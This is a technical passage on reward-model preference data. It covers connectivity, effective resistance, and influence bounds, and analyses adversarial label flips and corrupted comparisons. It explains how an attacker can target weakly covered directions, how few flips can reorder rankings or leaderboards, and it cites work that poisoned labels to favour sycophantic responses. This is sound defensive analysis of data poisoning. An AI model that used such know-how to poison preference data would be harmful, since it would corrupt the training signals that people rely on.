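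A pair is ordered correctly whenever the error in its estimated gap is smaller than the true gap, called the margin. The paper's bound on accuracy is the share of test pairs with a margin of at least k, minus a term proportional to 1/(k²λ_conn), with k chosen to give the best bound. So good accuracy should need both large margins and high connectivity.

They first test this on synthetic data with 16 random vectors, each of which serves as both a prompt and a response. The true reward is the cosine similarity between a two-layer neural network's outputs for the two vectors, and they train a second network of the same shape on sampled comparisons. To vary the connectivity, they draw losing responses that range from mostly very poor to mostly very good, and adjust the winners to keep the true reward the same. The connectivity degree is about 3.3 with uniformly drawn losers and falls to 0.03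 and 0.006 with the most extreme choices. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. They explain this by the worst case in the definition. A low value means that the data constrain some function in the class poorly, but that function need not be the true one.

For a neural network, the paper searches for the smallest ratio by gradient descent on f and g. The search may miss the worst pair, so it can only overestimate the connectivity degree. Repeated runs agreed within about 10% in the middle range, but their relative standard deviation was 96% at the extreme with the poorest losers. The values there are tiny, so this variation does not undermine the finding about low connectivity.

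In another experiment they chose the losing responses to maximise connectivity and multiplied the true reward by a constant to control the margins. Raising connectivity improved accuracy only when the margins were large. When the margins were small, the labels were too close to coin flips for any choice of comparisons to help.

The test on real data uses their linear reward on Llama embeddings, with 10,000 training pairs from each of four data sets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, the safety-focused PKU-SafeRLHF, and SHP, which derives preferences from votes on Reddit answers. All the test pairs come from UltraFeedback, with new labels from a stronger reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. The figures are averages over five random seeds.

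| Training data | Margin | Connectivity degree (×10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.77 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.53 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.83 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.26 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF have the lowest connectivity and the lowest accuracy. SHP has higher accuracy than both despite its smaller margins, which fits the theory. Within the low- and high-connectivity pairs, however, accuracy does not follow connectivity. UltraFeedback has higher accuracy than SHP, with larger margins but lower connectivity. PKU-SafeRLHF has marginally higher accuracy than HH-RLHF, with a quarter of the connectivity and a slightly smaller margin, though the difference in accuracy is within the noise. Four data sets are too few to separate the effects of connectivity and margin, and UltraFeedback also benefits from matching the test data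 in ways that neither may capture. The table gives the margins of the learned rewards, whose size may depend on when training stops, while the theorem concerns the margins of the true rewards.

The connectivity degree should be 1 when training and test comparisons have the same distribution, but for UltraFeedback tested on UltraFeedback it is 0.0009, which the paper does not explain. Sampling accounts for part of the gap, because 10,000 pairs are too few to estimate a covariance matrix with 4,096 rows well. If the difference vectors were normally distributed and Σ_Q were known exactly, random matrix theory would put the smallest eigenvalue near (1 − √0.41)², or about 0.13, which is still more than a hundred times the reported value. Embedding directions in which only a few pairs vary strongly could explain the rest, since a sample of training pairs may miss them almost entirely. The numbers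 are therefore better for ranking data sets under identical conditions than as absolute measures of coverage.

Adding functions to a class can lower its connectivity degree but never raise it, because the minimum then runs over more pairs. Pukdee and colleagues therefore suggest using the linear value as a quick check. If it is low, any class that includes the linear rewards has a value at least as low.

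### Random errors and deliberate ones

These bounds are for honest labels, whose errors are random and largely cancel out, but an attacker can choose errors that add up. The same conversion through λ_conn gives a bound for label flips in the linear model, though this is a short derivation, not one of the published theorems.

Suppose the attacker flips k of the m labels and the fitted weights move from θ to θ′, both finite. At each fit, Xᵀ(y − p) = 0, where y holds the labels and p the fitted probabilities. This is the feature version of the rule that predicted and actual wins must agree. Subtracting one condition from the other gives Xᵀ(p′ − p) = Xᵀδ, where δ has an entry of ±1 for each flipped label and 0 elsewhere. Let g = X(θ′ − θ) be the changes in the fitted gaps of the training comparisons. Multiplying both sides by θ′ − θ gives

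gᵀ(p′ − p) = gᵀδ.

Let w be the smallest value that p(1 − p) takes on any comparison between the two fits. Each probability changes by at least w times the change in its gap, so the left side is at least w|g|². The right side is at most √k·|g|. Therefore |g| ≤ √k/w, and the weights themselves satisfy

|θ′ − θ| ≤ √k / ( w·√(smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX) ).

This bound on the weights changes with the units of the features, as the eigenvalue does. The change in the score gaps of test pairs is a better measure of damage, and its mean square is at most

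(k/m) / (w²·λ_conn).

A penalty on large weights does not weaken either bound.

A similar inequality holds for honest label noise. Only the part of the noise that some weight vector can reproduce changes the fit, and with d features the expected squared length of this part is at most d/4. The bound therefore has d/(4m) in place of k/m. For the 160,000 comparisons of HH-RLHF and 4,096 features, this is 0.64%, the same as for an attacker who flips 1,024 labels. As the data set grows, the contribution of honest noise shrinks towards zero, but the bound on the damage from an attacker who flips a fixed share of the labels does not change.

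For real embeddings, the attack bound is too loose to guarantee much. With UltraFeedback's connectivity degree of 0.000896, flipping 1% of the labels could in principle move the test gaps by a root mean square of 13.4, more than the average margin of 11.3. This figure assumes w = 1/4, its largest possible value. At a fitted gap of 10, p(1 − p) is about 0.00005, which makes the bound thousands of times larger.

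This calculation combines three worst cases that an attacker can rarely achieve at once. It takes w from the most lopsided comparison, although most comparisons resist more strongly. It takes λ_conn from the weakest direction, and to achieve that worst case the flipped comparisons must push the weights in exactly that direction. The step to √k·|g| assumes that only the gaps on the flipped comparisons change, so the honest comparisons offer no resistance.

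The four-item graph, where C wins seven of ten meetings with D, shows how much the last assumption matters. One flip changes the gap between C and D by 0.44, while the bound allows 1.51, because the other nine comparisons of the pair limit the change. With two flips, the actual change is 0.85 and the bound is 2.13. The attacker's flips all push in the same direction, so their effect grows roughly in proportion to k, while the bound grows only as √k. The ratio of the bound to the actual change therefore shrinks as the attacker controls a larger share of the comparisons.

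In a reward model, the bound is nearly exact when only k comparisons cover some direction of feature space and the attacker can flip all of them so that the flips all push the same way along it. A weakly covered direction has few honest labels to oppose an attack, but also few labels to flip. Inserting comparisons avoids the second limit, because the attacker chooses each new comparison's difference vector and can place it along the weak direction.

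## Effective resistance, leverage and the effect of one flipped label

The connectivity degree summarizes a whole data set by its worst-covered direction. Most score gaps are better constrained than that, and an attacker usually cares about particular gaps. On a comparison graph, effective resistance measures the uncertainty in the score gap between each pair of items. A similar calculation gives the change in any gap when one label flips. Both calculations extend to features.

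### Effective resistance on a graph

Treat each comparison as an electrical resistor of 1 ohm between its two items. If a current of 1 ampere enters the network at item i and leaves at item j, the voltage difference between i and j is their effective resistance, R(i, j). Let a be the vector with +1 at i, −1 at j and 0 elsewhere. The voltages v satisfy Lv = a, because the current that flows out of each item along its comparisons must equal the current that enters it from outside. Hence

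R(i, j) = aᵀL⁺a,

where L⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the Laplacian, which undoes L for vectors whose entries sum to zero.

In the four-item graph, the single comparison between C and D gives R(C, D) = 1. A and C are connected by a direct path of 1 ohm and a parallel path of 2 ohms through B, so R(A, C) = 2/3. The path from A to D also includes the comparison between C and D, so R(A, D) = 2/3 + 1 = 5/3. If each comparison were a direct measurement of a score gap with error variance 1, these resistances would be the variances of the least-squares estimates of the gaps. Adding a comparison never increases any of these resistances.

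In a barbell graph with 100 items and one comparison per edge, the effective resistance is 0.04 between two items in the same half and 1.08 between items in different halves, provided neither item is part of the joining comparison. The spectral gap doesn't capture this difference. It is at most 0.04, so the general inequality R(i, j) ≤ 2/λ₂(L) gives an upper bound of at least 50 for both pairs.

### An error bound for each pair

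The bound that Han and colleagues prove for individual pairs uses a graph in which each comparison has weight p(1 − p), where p is the true win probability. Let R* and L* be the resistance and Laplacian of this graph, and κ the difference between the highest and lowest true scores. If κ stays bounded and λ₂(L*) grows faster than (log N)², then for large N, with probability at least 1 − 1/N², the error in every fitted gap satisfies

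|(û_i − û_j) − (u_i − u_j)| ≤ C·( √(e^κ · R*(i, j) · log N) + e^κ (log N)² / λ₂(L*) ).

The proof starts at the true scores and takes one Newton step, which would reach the maximum if the log-likelihood were exactly quadratic. The error after this step is linear in the label noise, and its variance for the pair i, j is exactly R*(i, j), which gives the first term. The second term bounds the remaining distance to the maximum-likelihood fit. This distance arises because the curvature of the log-likelihood changes as the scores move. These changes occur across the whole graph, so the second term depends on the spectral gap.

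The second term is not always negligible. Han and colleagues give an example in which two items are never compared with each other, but each is compared r times with each of the other N − 2 items. The true scores are ln 2 and −ln 2 for these two items and 0 for the rest. The fitted gap between the two has a random error with standard deviation 3/√((N − 2)r) and a bias of about 3/(4r). With 10,002 items and r = 100, the random error is about 0.003 and the bias 0.0075. Adding items creates more routes between the two, which reduces the random error, but each new item also adds a score to estimate, so the bias does not shrink.

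Han and colleagues show that when each pair is compared at most once and the graph is well connected, the resistance R(i, j) is close to 1/d_i + 1/d_j, where d_i is the number of comparisons that include item i. In reward data, however, no path connects responses to different prompts, so the resistance between them is infinite.

### Resistance and leverage with features

For a linear reward, the variance of a least-squares estimate of the gap z is

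zᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹z,

where z is the difference vector of any two responses to the same prompt. With one score per item, XᵀX is L and z is the vector a, so this is the effective resistance, with the pseudoinverse in place of the inverse. In the three-prompt example,

(XᵀX)⁻¹ = (1/3) · [[2,−1],[−1,2]],

and each of the three comparisons has the value 2/3, the same as the resistance between A and C in the four-item graph.

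The agreement holds only for gaps that correspond to a pair of items. For a test pair that trades one point of detail for one point of politeness, z = (1, −1) and the formula gives 2. This gap is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, −1), each with a value of 2/3. On a graph, R(i, k) is never larger than R(i, j) + R(j, k), so if each gap in a chain is well measured, the total is fairly well measured too. With features this guarantee fails, since 2 is larger than 2/3 + 2/3. The second comparison, (1, 1), constrains the sum of the two weights, so an error that raises one weight tends to lower the other, and the two errors add up in the difference.

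The leverage of a training comparison with difference vector x is xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x. The leverages sum to the trace of (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀX, which is the number of features d when the difference vectors span feature space. On a connected graph of N items, the sum is N − 1. The leverages sum to 3 × 2/3 = 2 in the three-prompt example and to 2/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 1 = 3 in the four-item graph.

Since the total leverage is fixed, the average, d/m, falls as the number of comparisons m grows. With 4,096 features, the average would be 0.026 for the 160,000 comparisons of HH-RLHF and 0.41 for a sample of 10,000. If each response had its own score instead, the average for HH-RLHF would be 1. Individual comparisons can still have high leverage when the average is low. The comparison between C and D has leverage 1 because nothing else constrains D, and a thousand extra comparisons among A, B and C would not change that.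 With features, a comparison likewise has leverage 1 if it is the only one that covers some direction.

### What one flip does

Let y be 1 if the first response won a comparison and 0 if it lost. The comparison contributes (p − y)x to the gradient of the loss. Flipping the label changes y by one, so the gradient changes by x or −x, whatever the current weights are. Yang and colleagues show that this holds for linear reward models and prove the corresponding result for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Their DPO result assumes log-linear policies, in which the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of features, up to a constant for each prompt. For neural networks, the change in the gradient depends on the current parameters.

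The fixed shift gives a lower bound on the number of flips an attacker needs. To make training end at chosen weights, the flips must cancel the gradient of the honest loss at those weights. If feature vectors have length at most 1, difference vectors have length at most 2, so in a linear reward model each flip shifts the gradient by at most 2. Cancelling a gradient of length G therefore takes at least G/2 flips.

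The new optimum follows from the first-order conditions of the two fits, which give Xᵀ(p′ − p) = ±x for one flip. For small changes, each entry of p′ − p is approximately p(1 − p) times the change in that comparison's gap. The left side is then H(θ′ − θ), where H is the information matrix, and so

change in gap z ≈ ±zᵀH⁻¹x.

The sign is positive if the flip favours the first response. The formula adapts Pregibon's standard 1981 influence formula for logistic regression.

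On a graph, zᵀH⁻¹x is the voltage across the flipped comparison when one unit of current flows between the two target items and each comparison has conductance p(1 − p). If all comparisons have the same p(1 − p), the effect of a flip is proportional to the current through the flipped comparison. Suppose each compared pair in the four-item graph has met 100 times and split the wins evenly, so that each pair has conductance 100 × 1/4 = 25. Of the current from A to C, 2/3 flows directly and 1/3 flows through B. Flipping one meeting between A and C moves the gap between them by (2/3)/25 = 0.027, flipping one between A and B moves it by 0.013, and flipping one between C and D does not move it.

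The same numbers appear in the three-prompt example if people judge each pair 100 times and split evenly. The gap z = (1, 0) moves by 0.027 if one label flips at the first prompt, by 0.013 if one flips at the second, and by −0.013 if one flips at the third. A flip at the third prompt changes the weight on detail even though the two responses there are equally detailed. It raises the weight on politeness, and the weight on detail then falls because the comparisons at the second prompt hold the sum of the two weights near its old value.

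With features, the effect of a flip on a gap depends on the similarity of the two difference vectors measured through H⁻¹, which can differ greatly from ordinary similarity. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but flipping the label of one changes the gap of the other. A test pair with z = (1, 2) has a positive dot product with (1, 0), but flipping the label at the first prompt does not change its gap. Distance between embeddings alone is therefore a poor guide to which flips affect which responses.

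In a comparison graph, flipping a direct comparison between items i and j moves the gap between them at least as much as any other flip, because when current flows from i to j, no two items have a larger voltage difference. This property also fails with features, where flipping a comparison whose responses differ more can have a larger effect. For a test pair that differs by half a point of detail, flipping a label at the first prompt, where the responses differ by a full point, has twice the effect of flipping a label on the test pair itself.

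### Near-certain comparisons

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even match and 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so a near-certain comparison carries about 1/25 of the information. When the model is nearly certain of most outcomes, H is small, so a flipped label moves the scores further.

Suppose two items have met 100 times and have no other opponents. If the record is 50–50, one flip changes the estimated score gap from 0 to ln(51/49), or 0.04. If the record is 99–1, flipping a win of the stronger item reduces the gap from 4.60 to 3.89, a change of 0.70. In both cases the predicted win probability changes by only one percentage point. In the 99–1 case, the stronger item still has a large lead after the flip, and erasing it would take 49 flips in total.

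A large shift in one weight can still reverse the order of other pairs of responses. Suppose one set of comparisons, with a 99–1 record, gives detail a weight of 4.6, and a separate set gives politeness a weight of 4.2. A response with one more point of detail and one less point of politeness than another then scores 0.4 higher. Flipping one label in the first set lowers the weight on detail by about 0.7 and reverses that order. This matters when a language model is trained on the scores, because its reward is the score itself, not the win probability.

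### Where the linear formula fails

For a 99–1 record, flipping one win to a loss changes the fitted gap by 0.70, but the linear formula predicts 1.01 because it keeps p(1 − p) fixed at 0.0099, and this factor nearly doubles as p falls to 0.98. Flipping the only loss instead gives a 100–0 record, for which the fitted gap is infinite, while the formula still predicts a finite change. In a model with features, the fit also diverges if a flip makes the labels separable.

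The proof by Han and colleagues uses the fact that p(1 − p) changes by at most a factor of two when a gap moves by up to 1/2. So if no training gap moves by more than 1/2 during a flip, the change in the flipped comparison's own gap is between half and twice the formula's prediction. The effects of several flips add up only as long as p(1 − p) stays roughly constant, so coordinated flips need separate treatment. Neural reward models add a further error because their features change during training.

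To first order, dropping a comparison moves a gap |y − p| times as much as flipping it, because a flip is the same as removing one label and inserting the opposite one. When C has won seven of ten meetings with D, removing one win reduces C's lead by 0.154, about a third of the effect of a flip. The first-order estimate is 0.143. The leverage here is 0.1, and dividing the estimate by one minus the leverage accounts for the curvature lost with the removed comparison and gives 0.159.

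### How a prior limits the damage

A penalty on large weights guarantees that no single comparison has an unlimited effect. A Gaussian prior, which assumes before seeing the data that each weight is normally distributed around 0 with variance σ², adds |θ|²/(2σ²) to the loss. Let G′ be the gradient of the penalised loss after a flip. At the old optimum θ the original gradient was zero, so G′(θ) = ±x, and at the new optimum θ′ it is zero. Because of the penalty, any two weight vectors satisfy

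(θ′ − θ)ᵀ(G′(θ′) − G′(θ)) ≥ |θ′ − θ|²/σ².

The left side is at most |θ′ − θ|·|x|, so |θ′ − θ| ≤ σ²|x|. Adding or removing a comparison changes the gradient by (p − y)x, which is shorter than x, so the same bound holds. With one score per item, |x| = √2. With features, the predicted score difference for a test pair with feature difference z changes by at most σ²|x||z|.

Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, prove a similar result for item scores and a wider family of outcomes, including graded ones. Changing, adding or removing one comparison moves the score vector by at most 4√2·r_max·σ², where r_max is the largest possible outcome and equals 1 for wins and losses. Their scores are half the usual ones. On a common scale their constant is twice the one above, apparently because their loss counts each pair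 in both orders. The bound grows without limit as σ² increases, and they show that no such bound exists for some models with unbounded outcomes. In their simulations with 500 items, a weak prior gave a slightly smaller error than no prior, so this protection need not reduce accuracy.

The limit does not depend on the number of honest comparisons, and a single label can still decide the order of two responses. If only one comparison covers some direction, with |x| = 1 and σ² = 1, the fitted gap is 0.40 in favour of the recorded winner. Flipping the label changes the gap to −0.40, which reverses the order of the two responses even though the change of 0.80 is within the limit of 1.

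### Leaderboards that depend on a few votes

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measures how few comparisons must be dropped to change which competitor ranks first in real Bradley–Terry rankings. For a pair of competitors, the method computes the first-order effect of dropping each comparison on the score gap and drops those that would reduce the gap most. It then refits the model without them to confirm each reported reversal.

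| Data | Comparisons | Dropped to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

In Chatbot Arena, two versions of GPT-4 ranked first and second. The two dropped votes were losses of the second-place version to much weaker models, and removing them moved it to first. GPT-5.1 rated the losing answer as clearly better in both cases. Upsets like these are the most effective comparisons to drop, because |y − p| is close to 1. Dropping comparisons at random does much less harm. When Huang and colleagues randomly dropped 1% of the comparisons, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials for Chatbot Arena and in every trial for the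 other data sets.

The narrow margin between the top two explains part of this fragility. After Huang and colleagues removed every vote involving the second-placed model, they had to drop 38 votes to change the leader. After they removed the second to fifth models, they had to drop 63, still only about 0.1% of the votes.

Every vote that their method dropped to change a top-ranked set in Chatbot Arena involved at least one of the two models that changed places. Effective resistance may explain this. In a well-connected graph, the voltage changes mostly at the two items where current enters and leaves, and the other items have nearly the same voltage. A comparison between two of those other items therefore has almost no effect on the score gap between the two models. Reward data have no fixed items where current enters and leaves.

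Fewer comparisons than these counts may be enough, because the method can miss groups of comparisons that matter only together. The influence formula in the appendix also has an extra factor p(1 − p) that does not follow from the paper's general formula. If the code includes that factor, the search gives too little weight to upsets and may have missed smaller sets. To first order, flipping the dropped votes would move the gap at least as far as dropping them. Flipping also lets an attacker use expected results, which have little effect when dropped. For example, flipping a win that had a probability of 0.95 has twenty times the effect of dropping it.

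### Influence in reward models

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) apply the same kind of calculation to a neural reward model to estimate how much each training comparison raises the loss on a small, trusted validation set. The formula has the form zᵀH⁻¹x, but with the gradient of the validation loss in place of z and the gradient of the training comparison's loss in place of x. For a linear reward, the second gradient is x multiplied by p − y, so the score depends on how surprising the label is as well as on the geometry.

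They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 15,000 helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF. In one experiment they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses, and in another they flipped 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones, which flatter the user or agree with them. The validation set for the first experiment contained 2,629 comparisons won by concise, helpful responses, and the set for the second contained 171 won by helpful responses without sycophancy. In both experiments, detecting flipped labels with influence scores worked better than every baseline, including GPT-4o and several outlier detectors. They also applied the method to the original data, and human annotators judged 47 of 100 flagged comparisons to be mislabelled.

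These results support the use of influence scores to find bad labels, but they are weaker evidence for the role of H⁻¹. With 42 million trainable parameters, H is too large to invert, so Min and colleagues use an approximation that replaces the inverse of an average with an average of inverses. This overestimates the effect of comparisons in well-covered directions, and in a space of this size probably brings the score close to a plain dot product of gradients. The method also tends to miss flipped labels with leverage near 1, which honest comparisons do least to correct. Such a label pulls the fit towards itself, so the model assigns it a high probability and its influence score is small.

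*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) bases a defence on the fixed gradient shift. One version removes the K comparisons whose flips would change the gradient most, and another gives them less weight. This selection does not depend on how surprising a label is, so it avoids the blind spot. However, a large change in the gradient can produce a small change in the scores, and vice versa, because H⁻¹ shrinks the effect in well-covered directions and enlarges it in weakly covered ones. Removing comparisons from a weakly covered direction also makes each remaining label in that direction more influential.

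## Cuts and majority conditions: when corruption cannot be undone

Min and colleagues could find flipped labels because the honest comparisons contradicted them. If enough corrupted comparisons agree with one another, the honest ones start to look like the errors, and no method can tell which set is correct. For item scores, when this happens depends on the cuts of the comparison graph. A cut divides the items into two groups, and an edge crosses the cut if it joins items in different groups.

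### A majority across every cut

Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions*, study an attacker who knows the true scores and all the data, and who can add, delete or alter edges. Each edge records the share of a pair's L comparisons that one item won. As L grows without limit, every clean edge gives the true win probability exactly. They prove that, in this limit, the true scores are identifiable if and only if more clean than corrupted edges cross every cut.

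Their example has five items and seven edges: 1–2, 1–3, 1–4, 2–4, 3–4, 3–5 and 4–5. With weights w = e^u, item i beats item j with probability w_i/(w_i + w_j). The attacker wants to promote items 1 and 2 and alters only the three edges that join them to the rest.

| Item | True weight | False weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7/70 | 14/70 |
| 2 | 14/70 | 28/70 |
| 3 | 14/70 | 8/70 |
| 4 | 14/70 | 8/70 |
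| 5 | 21/70 | 12/70 |

Item 1's recorded chance of beating items 3 and 4 rises from 1/3 to 7/11, and item 2's chance of beating item 4 rises from 1/2 to 7/9. The attacker has in effect added ln 3.5, about 1.25, to the scores of items 1 and 2, which moves item 1 from last place to second. Edges within either group depend only on score differences inside it, so they fit the false weights as well as the true ones. All seven edges now agree with the false weights, so the data contain no sign of the attack.

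The attacker needs to change only two of the three crossing edges. If only 1–3 and 1–4 change, the false weights match six of the seven edges and the true weights match five. If only 1–3 changes, the true weights still match the most edges, because at least three edges cross every cut that separates items 1 and 3. Item 5 is more vulnerable because it has only two edges, and altering either one leaves two possible scores that fit equally well.

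The proof that a clean majority is enough compares the true scores with any rival set, grouping the items by how much the rival changes their scores. An edge within a group fits both sets of scores or neither, and an edge between groups fits at most one. The edges that leave any one group form a cut. Most of them are clean and fit the true scores, so the rival contradicts most of the edges across that cut. Therefore, only the true scores agree with a majority of edges across every cut.

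An attacker needs to corrupt only a few edges to break a sparse cut. In the barbell, altering the one edge that joins the halves undetectably shifts the scores of one half relative to the other. In a star with one edge per item, altering any edge does the same to the item it connects. Agarwal and colleagues examined two real data sets, one of comparisons between GIFs and one from YouTube, and found cuts in both that a single corrupted edge would break.

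### One quarter per item in random graphs

Random graphs with enough edges have no sparse cuts. Agarwal and colleagues let each of n items be compared with each other item with probability p, where p is at least a large constant times (log n)/n. The attacker can add, delete and alter edges, but the total changes at each item are limited to a share γ of its edges. For large n, the true scores are almost certainly identifiable if γ is below 1/4, but the best attack almost certainly makes them unidentifiable if γ is above 1/4.

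The one-quarter threshold comes from the cut that divides the items into equal halves. About half of each item's edges cross that cut, and the attacker must corrupt just over half of those, or just over a quarter of the item's edges. For an uneven cut, a larger share of the smaller group's edges cross it, so the attacker needs more than a quarter of each of those items' edges. Without a per-item limit, an attacker could target a single item and corrupt just over half of its edges. For other graphs, even a per-item limit of a quarter may not be enough. When two dense groups have few edges between them, an attacker can succeed by corrupting a tiny share of each item's edges.

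Below the threshold, one can quickly check a proposed set of scores, because only the true scores agree with more than three quarters of every item's edges. This check does not find the scores, so Agarwal and colleagues add a filter that removes suspect edges before an ordinary fit.

### Filtering by inconsistent cycles

On a clean edge, the ratio of the two win probabilities equals the ratio of the two weights, so the product of these ratios around a cycle of clean edges is 1. If the product is not 1, at least one edge in the cycle is corrupted, but we cannot tell which from the cycle alone. With finite L, the filter allows for sampling noise. The filter gives each edge a suspicion value between 0 and 1 and minimizes the total of these values under two constraints. The values on each short inconsistent cycle must add up to at least 1, and the values on each item's edges must add up to no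 more than a fixed share of its number of edges. This linear program can be solved efficiently. The filter then deletes edges with high values and fits the scores to the rest.

The proven tolerance is a fraction log(np)/(125 log n) of each item's edges, where np is the average number of opponents. This is at most 0.8%, far below one quarter. With 10,000 items and 100 opponents each, it is 0.4%, or less than one edge per item.

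The experiments were more encouraging. Agarwal and colleagues randomly split the items in graphs of 50 into two halves and corrupted between 5% and 25% of each item's edges to the other half, with 50 trials at each level. The filter's error stayed flat until the corruption rate became too large, while the errors of two standard methods, including maximum likelihood, rose steadily. Two small sets of real rankings gave similar results.

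### The same count with features

The counting argument extends to linear rewards. The extension below is derived from the definitions and is not a published theorem about reward models. Suppose each comparison has a recorded gap, the log-odds in its record. For a clean comparison with difference vector x, the gap is exactly θ·x, where θ holds the true weights. For a corrupted one, it is some other number.

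Count how many recorded gaps each candidate weight vector reproduces. The true θ reproduces all the clean ones and none of the corrupted ones. A rival θ + h fails on every clean comparison with x·h ≠ 0. It can gain only corrupted comparisons with x·h ≠ 0, because where x·h = 0 it predicts the same gap as θ. Therefore θ is the unique most consistent weight vector, whatever the corrupted records contain, exactly when

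for every h ≠ 0, the clean comparisons with x·h ≠ 0 outnumber the corrupted ones with x·h ≠ 0.

If this fails for some h, an attacker can make θ + h fit at least as well as θ by setting the corrupted gaps to match θ + h. The condition also implies full rank, because both sides are zero in any direction that no comparison covers, and the condition then fails.

With one feature per item, h is a list of score changes, and x·h ≠ 0 for an edge whose two items change by different amounts. If h is 1 on one group and 0 on the other, these are the edges across a cut, so the cut condition is necessary. It is also sufficient, because when h takes several values, we can group the items with equal values and add up the majorities over the cuts around each group. This sum counts every edge between groups exactly twice, so clean edges still outnumber corrupted ones among the edges with x·h ≠ 0.

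In the three-prompt example, each of the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1) affects only two of the three comparisons, just as only two edges cross any cut of a triangle. One corrupted record is therefore enough to produce a tie. Recorded gaps of 1, 1 and 1 are inconsistent, since the first and third should add up to the second, but any two of them give a possible θ. If three separate groups of annotators judge every pair, each direction affects at least six records, and the true θ can be recovered even if any two records are corrupted.

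### The nearest published theorems

The closest published result, from Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi's *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (2012), concerns how many sensors an attacker can control before it becomes impossible to recover a system's state from the readings. With one reading per sensor, q corrupted sensors are correctable exactly when every nonzero change of state affects more than 2q sensors. If the sensors are comparisons and the state is θ, this is the direction-wise condition for an attacker who may choose any q comparisons. On a graph, it requires every cut to have more than 2q edges.

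Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, frame the same problem as one of error correction. In their example of the limit, half the measurements match one set of unknowns and half match another, so no decoder can determine which set is correct.

Features make the count harder to compute. Standard algorithms find the smallest cut of a graph quickly, but Fawzi and colleagues point out that computing the number of correctable errors for a general matrix is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Finding the most consistent weights is also NP-hard in general.

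### Why the count is too reassuring

Real embeddings would usually satisfy the majority condition easily. If the features are generic, meaning that any d difference vectors are linearly independent, at most d − 1 comparisons can have x·h = 0 for the same nonzero h, so every direction affects at least m − d + 1 of the m comparisons. For HH-RLHF's 160,000 comparisons and 4,096 features, the truth would remain the most consistent answer even if any 77,952 records (48.7%) were corrupted.

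This figure depends on exact records. Suppose 90 pairs of responses differ by one point in detail and by a tiny amount in politeness, which is different for each pair and lies between −0.01 and 0.01. Another 10 pairs differ by one point in politeness only. The attacker alters six of those 10 so that they all imply a politeness weight one point too high. Any change to the weights that affects the 10 pairs also affects at least 89 of the other 90, so it affects at least 93 clean comparisons and only six altered ones. With exact records, an analyst could therefore find the true weights.

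Suppose people judge each pair 100 times and the pairs are close to even. The standard error of a recorded gap is then about 0.2, while the false politeness weight changes the gaps of the 90 pairs by at most 0.01. Even combined, these changes amount to less than half a standard error. In practice, only the 10 politeness pairs provide evidence about the politeness weight, and six of them support the attacker's false value.

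A better measure adds up the sizes of x·h. It corresponds to a fit that minimises the sum of the absolute differences between recorded and fitted gaps, called least absolute deviations. Moving from θ to θ + h raises this sum by |x·h| for each clean comparison and lowers it by at most |x·h| for each corrupted one. The fit therefore returns exactly θ, whatever the corrupted records contain, when

for every h ≠ 0, the sum of |x·h| over clean comparisons exceeds the sum over corrupted ones.

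In the example, the clean sum for politeness is at most 4.9 and the corrupted sum is 6, so the fit can fail. Flores and Briceño-Arias (2013) prove in *Regularization of ℓ1 minimization for dealing with outliers and noise* that exact recovery from any k errors is guaranteed if and only if the same inequality holds for every possible set of k corrupted measurements. Fawzi and colleagues prove an equivalent result for their sensors.

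Flores and Briceño-Arias also add ordinary noise to every measurement. Let c be the smallest share of the sum of |x·h| that remains, over all directions h, after removing any k comparisons. If c is above 1/2, k errors change the fitted gaps, relative to a least-squares fit without those errors, by an average of at most 2/(2c − 1) times the average size of the part of the noise that no weights can reproduce. This factor grows from 2.5 at c = 0.9 to 20 at c = 0.55.

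A direction h is easy to corrupt when a few comparisons account for most of the sum of |x·h|, because the weighted condition requires an attacker to control only half of that sum. If 10 comparisons account for nearly all of it, corrupting the six largest is enough, even if thousands of others each contribute a little. The connectivity degree does not measure this concentration, because it depends on a direction's total coverage, not on how many comparisons provide it.

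On a graph, the count and the weighted sum give the same condition. As a threshold rises from the lowest value of h to the highest, it defines a cut at each level, and an edge x crosses these cuts over a stretch of length |x·h|. If clean edges are the majority across every cut, they therefore also have the larger sum of |x·h| for every h. So least absolute deviations, which is a linear program, recovers the true item scores from exact records on any graph that meets the cut condition. Agarwal and colleagues left open whether an efficient method exists for all such graphs. This derivation gives one for exact records, but not for finite samples.

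### No fixed quarter for features

The one-quarter threshold limits the share of each item's edges that an attacker may corrupt. In HH-RLHF each response has only one comparison, so such a limit either forbids all corruption or permits corrupting every comparison. *CURATRON* (2024), a method for ranking responses from corrupted preferences, treats missing comparisons as sparse corruption. In HH-RLHF nearly all of the 51 billion possible pairs of responses are missing, so this corruption would be far from sparse.

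The random graph also fixes the share of edges across each cut, while the spread of x·h depends on the embeddings. For normally distributed difference vectors with many comparisons per feature, the largest 24% of the values of |x·h| make up half of the sum in any direction. The closeness of this figure to one quarter is a coincidence. If only 1,000 of 160,000 comparisons have nonzero x·h for some direction h, and |x·h| is equal across them, 500 corrupted records, or 0.3% of the data, are enough.

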